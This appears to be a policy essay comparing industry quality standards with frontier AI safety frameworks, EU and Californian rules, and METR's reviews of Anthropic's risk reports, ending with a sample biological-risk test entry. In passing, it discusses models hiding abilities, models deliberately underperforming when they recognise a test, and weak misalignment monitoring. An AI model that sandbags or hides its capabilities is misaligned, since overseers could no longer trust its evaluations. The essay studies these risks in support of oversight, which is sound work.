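Both kinds of document set out the same basic procedure. Senior people are responsible for the risks, and the company compares its findings with criteria set in advance, acts on the result, and updates the procedure from time to time.

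The ISO standards ask an organisation to start by describing what its product is for and then search widely for what could go wrong, whereas frontier safety frameworks mostly begin with a short list of catastrophes. The list focuses attention on the worst outcomes, but a company may miss a danger that is not on it, which fits SaferAI's finding on unknown risks.

The other main difference between safety standards and AI developers' frameworks is how they measure risk. The standards combine the likelihood of harm with its severity, and some industries set numerical limits. In aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI developers instead set thresholds for a model's abilities and rarely explain how an ability would lead to harm.

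An invented example shows how much is missing. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year:

20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200

If a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected death toll rises to 600. Testing the model helps to estimate that increase, but not how many groups will try or how many people an attack would kill. A developer therefore has some excuse for assessing only the model's abilities, which it can test. But it cannot claim that the remaining risk is acceptable without at least a rough estimate of the other numbers.

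Ziosi and colleagues also found that frameworks tend to leave their definition of risk implicit, give few reasons for their thresholds, and seldom explain how they combine the results of several tests. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the devices could matter. Some developers likewise use earlier or comparable models to decide how much testing a new model needs, but it is unclear whether they examine the differences as carefully.

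ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 have gaps too. They do not explicitly cover channels for reporting serious incidents, and they rarely mention tests by outsiders. They also omit a useful practice in Anthropic's and Microsoft's frameworks, which is to run a quick test for early signs of danger to decide whether a model needs a full evaluation. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and it published ISO 31000 in 2018, before anyone was selling general-purpose models like today's.

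The memo does not cover management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 in detail. It is also not fully independent of the SaferAI assessment, because three of its contributors came from SaferAI and one of them, Siméon Campos, worked on both.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having a safety framework with the contents the Code requires.

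Some of those rules are testable. Under Measure 4.1, a company must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. An official could ask how the company measures a tier and record a failure if it has no answer. Google DeepMind's "historical rates" might not pass. But each company still decides where to set its tiers.

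The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules, lists the contents of a report, which an official can check for: the incident's start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis.

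Commitment 8 deals with who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. It has three parts:

- **Measure 8.1** requires the company to define and assign four responsibilities, which are risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.
- **Measure 8.2** requires it to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- **Measure 8.3** requires it to promote a healthy risk culture, in which those people take a reasoned and balanced approach.

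In a typical company, the managers who build and release models would own the risks. A risk team would support and monitor them, internal auditors would provide assurance that the work is adequate, and the board would oversee the whole arrangement. The company has to describe this arrangement in its framework, so an official can look for four responsibilities and a name or post beside each. Many of the 2025 frameworks would have fallen short here, since the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Measure 8.3 is much harder to fail, for the same reason that the duty to promote "quality culture" in the new ISO 9001 is.

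The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret these measures. According to its abstract, the report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because companies most need clarification there. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities.

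The report explains Commitment 8 without changing it, much as ISO 9000-3 explained a general standard for software. Its advice may carry more weight than ISO 9000-3's, because the Commission that published it also enforces the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026).

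She objects that the Office still has to work with definitions that the companies partly write. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, on which companies would have to state what they decided but would remain free to decide as they like. Lenient choices would then be visible and easier to compare with competitors' choices, though the list would not make them stricter.

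GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the same problem in biological risk evaluations. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their results.

The Code has nevertheless begun to serve as a shared base. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had set out how its safety work matches the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for developers that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on the existing frameworks and Californian law.

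### California makes companies keep their word

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and uses them to assess its models. It must also cover models the developer uses only internally.

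A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as one. The law makes once-voluntary promises enforceable, but the company still chooses most of them. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, since skipping an outside test can break the law if the developer promised one for every model, but not if it said only that it "may consider" them. AS9100's rule on counterfeit parts has the same weakness.

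The maximum fine is also small for companies with revenues in the billions. Publicity may matter more, because a court or regulator would be confirming that a company had broken its own safety rules.

Most countries have not gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision on assessing AI risk, but 46% of those provisions assign the assessment to a public authority rather than to the companies.

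### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue step by step that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

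In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether the report was right to conclude that the risk was low. An audit of procedure would instead check that the report exists, that the right people approved it and that it came out on time. The three METR researchers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

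This finding is more useful than a pass. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, the safety argument will weaken as models become more capable, even if Anthropic follows all its procedures. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

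The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto it or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and a point of method during the company's review, but no conclusions. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it. A company with a veto could suppress a less favorable review, and the public might never learn that it existed.

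METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered models that automate AI research. METR used extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

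The framework alone cannot settle this substantive disagreement. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so the same company was changing the threshold and judging whether its models had crossed it. An outside reviewer can at least record a second opinion.

These reviews were part of a series. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and updated that review to reflect changes that Anthropic planned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a voluntary pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. METR also helped invent the frameworks, so it has some stake in their success, although its criticisms of Anthropic suggest that this has not made it lenient.

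### Auditors first, standards later

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

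The accord addresses a weakness in external auditing, on which Google DeepMind and Meta each scored only 10% in the SaferAI assessment. But the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company could hire a firm that knows accounting controls and then find that the standards call for people who can evaluate models.

Until the standards arrive, an auditor could check whether a company follows its own framework, which would catch a skipped test but not a threshold that is too high. The word "hire" suggests that each company will pick and pay its auditor, the arrangement that led to widespread false reports in Gujarat. The standards could reduce the problem by requiring a second firm to repeat some of the auditor's work, or by barring companies from vetoing what the auditor publishes.

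### Extending the standards or replacing them

The new American standards could build on ISO's texts or start afresh. The case for starting afresh is that most AI risk standards suit narrow AI, meaning systems that do one job. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 were largely developed before frontier models emerged. Under the usual procedure, a company first describes the system's intended use. A firm selling recruitment software can do this in a paragraph. A frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other companies build with it, so the description would be either impractically long or too vague to help.

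The 2026 paper keeps the stages of ISO 31000 (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) and examines problems at each one, without concluding that developers should abandon the standards. It sorts the problems into three kinds: questions on which scientists have not agreed, conflicts between frontier AI and established risk management, and problems with known solutions that companies do not apply.

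This sorting gives the best reason for extending the standards. A standard's approach needs to change only where it conflicts with frontier AI, as it does on intended use. Nobody yet knows how to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe, and a new standard would not change that. Internal audit, by contrast, has existed in banking and aviation for decades. A company that copied its best peers on governance would score 75%, while the median is 20%, so most of the governance gap comes from companies not adopting known practices.

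A standard for frontier models could therefore keep the ISO procedure and add what frontier safety frameworks do better, such as capability thresholds, early warning tests and outside evaluations. The 2025 Oxford memo recommends such a combination, and the Berkeley profile already attempts one based on NIST's framework.

However, a standard that extended ISO 31000 without changing anything in it would keep its broad definition of risk, which was part of the Commission's reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001. The 2026 paper avoids this by using the structure of ISO 31000 but giving priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Under that definition, a company could not rank the loss of a customer above a biological attack.

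## The cases compared, and a sample profile entry for frontier models

The table covers the five industry versions of ISO 9001 and the three efforts to specialise AI risk management. "Effect" here means an effect on products or safety, not on the number of certificates.

| Case | Who demanded it | How it adapts the base text | What a firm can fail | Who checks and who pays | What happened when the base text changed | Evidence of effect |
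|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (QS-9000, then IATF 16949) | Carmakers | Adds to ISO 9001 | A missing part approval, or a result below the carmaker's limit | Certification bodies that the carmakers recognise; the supplier pays | QS-9000 expired, and its successor followed ISO's rewrites | Fewer defects but more late deliveries at one company's suppliers, with no comparison group |
| Aerospace (AS9100) | Aircraft makers | Adds to ISO 9001 | A part that does not match its drawing, or an incomplete first article inspection | Certification bodies, which aerospace companies observe; the supplier pays | The industry rewrote it each time; the next edition is late | One survey of Spanish quality directors |
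| Medical devices (ISO 13485) | Regulators and device makers | Separate standard since 2003 | A missing device file or complaint procedure | Government inspectors in the US; in Europe, notified bodies that the maker pays | It stayed with ISO 9001's 2008 structure | Inspectors' findings, but no measured change in injuries |
| Telecoms (TL 9000) | Telephone companies and suppliers | Adds to ISO 9001, with shared measurements | A missing monthly report | Certification bodies; the supplier pays | It still reproduces the 2015 text | Better figures over time, from certified firms only |
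| Software (ISO 9000-3 and TickIT) | ISO and the British government | Guide with no new requirements | Only ISO 9001 itself | Certification bodies with specially trained auditors; the firm pays | The guide lagged by three to six years, with little harm | None for the guide |
| European AI quality standard (EN 18286) | European Commission | Separate standard | A missed test or a late incident report | Mostly the provider itself, at its own cost | No revision yet | None yet, as the duties start in December 2027 |
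| NIST profiles | The White House for generative AI; Berkeley researchers on their own initiative | Select and add outcomes, all voluntary | Nothing, unless a contract or regulator adopts them | Nobody | NIST is revising the framework; the profiles use the 2023 numbering | None |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Governments at the Seoul summit, then the EU and California | No shared base text at first; the Code of Practice is becoming one | The company's own promises, and the Code if it signed | The company, the EU's AI Office, and reviewers whom the company invites | Companies rewrite their own texts | Scores for documents and a few outside reviews, but nothing on harm |

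### Power, wording and inspection

Most of the controls that changed how firms worked came from someone who could refuse the firms' goods or punish them. Suppliers adopted QS-9000 because they could not bid for Ford's work without it. The Capability Maturity Model spread through the Pentagon's purchasing, and TickIT through British accreditation. Japan's large carmakers controlled their suppliers closely without asking for a certificate. By contrast, no developer can fail the Berkeley profile, although it describes more concrete tests than much of ISO 9001.

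Power therefore seems to matter more than wording, though eight cases cannot prove it. Strong buyers also tend to write precise requirements, so power and precise wording usually occur together. ISO 13485 comes closest to a clean test because its wording stayed the same when it became American law in February 2026, but the FDA was already enforcing a similar regulation of its own.

The wording of a standard or framework still limits what powerful buyers and regulators can enforce. Telephone companies had buying power and agreed on how to count late deliveries, but TL 9000 sets no target, so a firm could deliver only 30% of its orders on time and still be certified. California can fine a frontier developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer that promises little can easily comply.

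Some failures had neither cause. The FAA had legal power over Boeing and evidence of repeated trouble, but used that power only after the door plug came off. TÜV Rheinland could have withheld PIP's certificate, but it never compared the company's gel purchases with its implant sales. A precise rule backed by a penalty does little good if the inspector sees only what the firm has prepared.

The choice between a guide, additions and a separate standard mattered most when ISO revised ISO 9001. Industries that had added to the text, such as carmaking, had to rewrite their own documents or keep certifying to an outdated base. Device regulators avoided this by not following the revision, but the gap between their standard and ISO 9001 grew. The software guide could lag for years because firms' certificates referred to ISO 9001 directly. NIST's profiles add to a base that is about to change, so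 they will have a milder form of the carmakers' problem.

The last column has too little evidence to rank the eight approaches by results. None of the studies compared firms under a sector standard with similar firms that had only the generic one. The best experiment, on pollution audits in Gujarat, tested how to pay auditors, not a standard.

### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

**Frontier AI has few developers and no dominant buyer.** Ford could drop a supplier because other firms made the same hose. Frontier developers sell to many customers, most too small to dictate terms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on severe risks, was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

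A government can take the buyer's place, as it does for medical devices, and the small number of frontier developers makes its job easier. Under the Code, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Fifteen developers with one such model each would send the AI Office 30 reports a year. The Code's drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, about three per report, so it could read each one in full. Aerospace certification bodies, which renewed 5,301 certificates in 2025, have to rely on samples.

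That advantage could disappear. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or replace it with a better one. Having few developers also rules out TL 9000's anonymous averages, because any developer could guess whose results were whose, so published results would have to name the developers.

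**Capabilities that change within months.** The carmakers began revising IATF 16949 in October 2024 and expect to publish in mid-2027. Several generations of AI models will have been replaced by then. When carmakers need a change sooner, they can revise their lists of customer-specific requirements in weeks. A standard for frontier models could likewise set the general procedure and leave limits and tests to a separate list.

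It could also tie tests to events instead of dates. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares developers' policies as they stood in October 2024. OpenAI promised to test its models after every doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for more efficient methods. Google DeepMind's interval was a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning. If a new model used 36 times the effective compute of the last one tested, OpenAI's rule would require five tests and Google DeepMind's would require two. Giving the finished model a powerful new tool would not increase either count, so a good trigger must also cover changes after training.

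The drawback of fast revision is that a company that can tighten its rules in a week can loosen them just as quickly, as has already happened with the frontier frameworks. The Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but the company doesn't need anyone's approval for the change. The carmakers' lists avoid this problem because one firm revises the list and another has to follow it.

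**Harms without a measured failure rate.** A supplier can count bad shafts, but nobody can count biological attacks that a new model has made possible. Nuclear regulators have a similar difficulty. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A hundred reactors exactly at that limit would have one such accident a century on average:

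100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 accidents a year

Regulators can't check that figure by observation, so operators calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which fail often enough to be counted. France's limit is ten times stricter. Britain relies less on numbers and asks each operator for a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

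AI developers can measure some of the parts too. Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a filter on dangerous requests and fail every time. If 1% of attempts really succeeded, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. But attackers, unlike faulty valves, learn from their failures and share what works. Developers can therefore use the nuclear method to put numbers on some steps, but the total remains a judgement, which is a reason to prefer Britain's written arguments, which outsiders can challenge.

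Waiting for better data is a poor alternative. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries adopted risk limits only after a well-known accident. The United States, for example, passed its safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

General-purpose models are used across sectors, and Barrett and colleagues say that their profile for these models does not provide all the guidance that particular industries may need. The practical answer is to have one standard for how developers build and test the model, and to leave its use to each industry's own rules. The standard should refer to those rules instead of summarising them. Plante reports that aerospace reviewers objected when a draft touched on subjects such as information security without citing the detailed standards that already existed.

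The division leaves a gap where a model and its use combine. A developer might test a model with web search, and a laboratory might then connect it to robots that mix chemicals. The developer did not foresee the robots, and the laboratory cannot repeat the developer's tests. As a modest remedy, developers could publish a list of the tools they tested with, so that customers who connect other tools know the combination is untested. An auditor could easily check whether the list exists, but the list would not prevent the laboratory from using the robots.

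### A sample entry for MEASURE 2.6

The entry below is an illustration that neither NIST nor anyone else has adopted, and most of its numbers are guesses. MEASURE 2.6, the framework's outcome on safety evaluation, requires organisations to evaluate safety regularly and keep risk within their tolerance. The entry keeps that text and adds to it, as the carmakers did with ISO 9001. It covers only the risk that a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, because other risks need other tests.

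The entry uses "shall" so that a firm can be found not to comply. NIST says even the detailed advice in its Playbook is neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full, so the entry would bind developers only if a law, a contract or a regulator adopted it. Below, "the regulator" means whichever authority adopted it.

> **Definition of risk.** Risk is the probability of harm to people, property or the environment, combined with the severity of that harm. The developer shall exclude its own profits and losses from the estimate.

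This definition comes from the medical device standards. It is narrower than NIST's, so a developer cannot weigh the danger of an attack against the cost of a delayed launch. It also covers people who have never bought anything from the developer.

> **Trigger.** The developer shall complete the full test before anyone outside the teams that build and test the model, including other employees, can use it. Before releasing a version with further training, new tools or more computing power per answer, the developer shall run a short automated test. It shall repeat the full test if the new version scores more than two percentage points higher on the short test than the last fully tested version, or if six months have passed since the last full test.

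This entry is based on first article inspection in aerospace, which a firm must repeat after a change that invalidates the earlier results. Each update must be compared with the last fully tested version. If the developer compared each update with the previous one, ten updates that each added 1.5 points would add 15 points without triggering a new test. The six months match the Code's reporting interval. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but this entry starts earlier because employees could also misuse a model.

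> **Required test.** The developer shall recruit at least 200 adults without laboratory training and randomly assign them to two equal groups. Both groups shall attempt the same harmless tasks, which stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. One group shall use the internet without generative AI. The other shall use the internet and the model, with the model's safeguards off and the best prompts and tools the developer can find.

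The fixed method follows TL 9000, whose members could compare outages only after agreeing on what to count. Fixing the baseline matters most, because uplift could always look small if the baseline kept moving to newer tools.

The test may mislead, because success at a harmless task may not predict success with a real weapon, and a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly. The Code requires developers to minimise the second risk but does not specify how. A study with 200 people might also take longer than the 20 business days considered enough for most evaluations under the Code, so the entry uses a short test for routine updates.

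> **Threshold.** The model fails if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the difference between the two groups' success rates is 20 percentage points or more. A developer may use or release a failed model only if the model passes the same test with its safeguards on, after a red team has taught the participants the best ways it found to get around them.

The written limit comes from the car industry, where the customer sets a number and can reject a part that misses it. Suppose 10% of the internet group succeed and 25% of the group using the model do. The measured difference is 15 points, but with 100 people in each group the upper confidence limit is about 24 points, so the model fails. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper confidence limit falls to about 19 points and the model passes. Uncertainty counts against the developer, which can reduce it by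 running a larger test. The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty.

The threshold has the weakest evidence of anything in the entry. A capability index of 1.33 corresponds to a predictable number of defective shafts, but nobody knows how many attacks a difference of 20 points would add, so the right threshold could be 5 points or 40.

A common number is still better than leaving each developer to choose. In their 2024 comparison, Behrens and Özcan considered a model that could help a science student create a pathogen. Anthropic's policy would have stopped development, while OpenAI's would have stopped only deployment. They also point out that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, governments define the acceptable risk and firms have to prove that they meet it. For this entry, the profile's owner would set the number.

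The owner could instead follow TL 9000 and collect comparable results for a year before setting any limit. That would probably produce a better number, and the software industry's experience is a reason to avoid strict rules in an unsettled field. But setting a provisional number now seems the smaller mistake, because waiting would leave a year without a limit, and a developer cannot recall a model whose weights it has made public.

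> **Evidence.** The developer shall date and file the test plan before the test starts. For ten years after release, it shall keep the plan, every participant's results, a record of the exact version tested, and a log of every test it started, including those it abandoned.

Carmakers require a similar file before they approve a part, and device makers must keep one for each type of device. The ten years come from the Code, which also requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The log is meant to stop developers from rerunning the study until they get a lucky result.

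The PIP case showed that a firm can falsify its own file, so an auditor needs records that the test team does not write. If the developer's accounts show payments to 600 participants but its file contains one study of 200, the results of up to two studies may be missing.

> **Authority to stop a release.** The developer shall name an executive who must approve each release in writing. That executive shall have no responsibility for research, products or sales, and no pay that depends on a release. Only the board may overrule a refusal, and it shall send its reasons to the regulator before doing so. Nobody may approve a model that has failed the threshold.

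ISO/TS 16949 required suppliers to have staff on every shift with the authority to stop production. The Code similarly bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from also running research or products. It also lets developers proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) assesses eight developers against this rule.

The entry requires a signature because a power to object works only if somebody notices a problem. At Boeing, the inspection of the door plug depended on a removal record that nobody made. Under this entry, an auditor can report any release that lacks a signature. None of the studies in the eight cases measured whether the authority to withhold a signature reduces harm, and an executive may be slow to use it if the chief executive can dismiss them.

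> **Audit.** The regulator shall choose an outside evaluator at random from a list of qualified ones and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. The evaluator shall have at least 20 business days to repeat a fifth of the tasks with new participants, and access to the developer's payment and computing records. The evaluator may publish its findings. The developer may remove only details that would help an attacker, and the published text shall mark each removal.

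Most of this copies the Gujarat trial, including choosing auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating a fifth of the work. This element has the best evidence of any here, though dust from a chimney is far easier to measure than a model's effect on amateurs. For AI, the evidence is mainly opinion. In a survey of experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that independent audits before deployment would reduce it. The minimum time is a response to a case that Behrens and Özcan describe, in which an outside evaluator of OpenAI's o1 model did not have enough time to finish its tests.

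Qualified evaluators are hard to find. If only three organisations are qualified, choosing one at random gives little protection against friendly relations between them and the developers. The Code excuses a developer that has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This entry has no such exception, so a shortage of evaluators would delay releases. The delays would be expensive, but they would give developers a reason to pay for training more evaluators.

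> **Updates.** This entry quotes MEASURE 2.6 in full from the 2023 edition of the AI Risk Management Framework and adds to it. If NIST changes or renumbers the outcome, the 2023 wording shall apply until the profile's owner issues a new version, which it shall do within six months. The owner shall review the test and the threshold every six months and publish its reasons for each change. No change shall apply to a test that has already begun.

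The rule is a response to QS-9000, which spent its last three years tied to an edition of ISO 9001 that ISO had withdrawn. FDA had the opposite concern and adopted a specific edition of ISO 13485, so that a revision by ISO could not change American law. The entry also uses a fixed reference but adds a deadline, because FDA's last change to its regulation took four years. This matters now because NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook only afterwards, so the two may not match for a while.

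The owner should not be a group of developers, since they would be rewriting limits on themselves. But developers know the most about the tests, so the owner could publish proposed changes for comment, as FDA did with device makers, and answer the objections before deciding.
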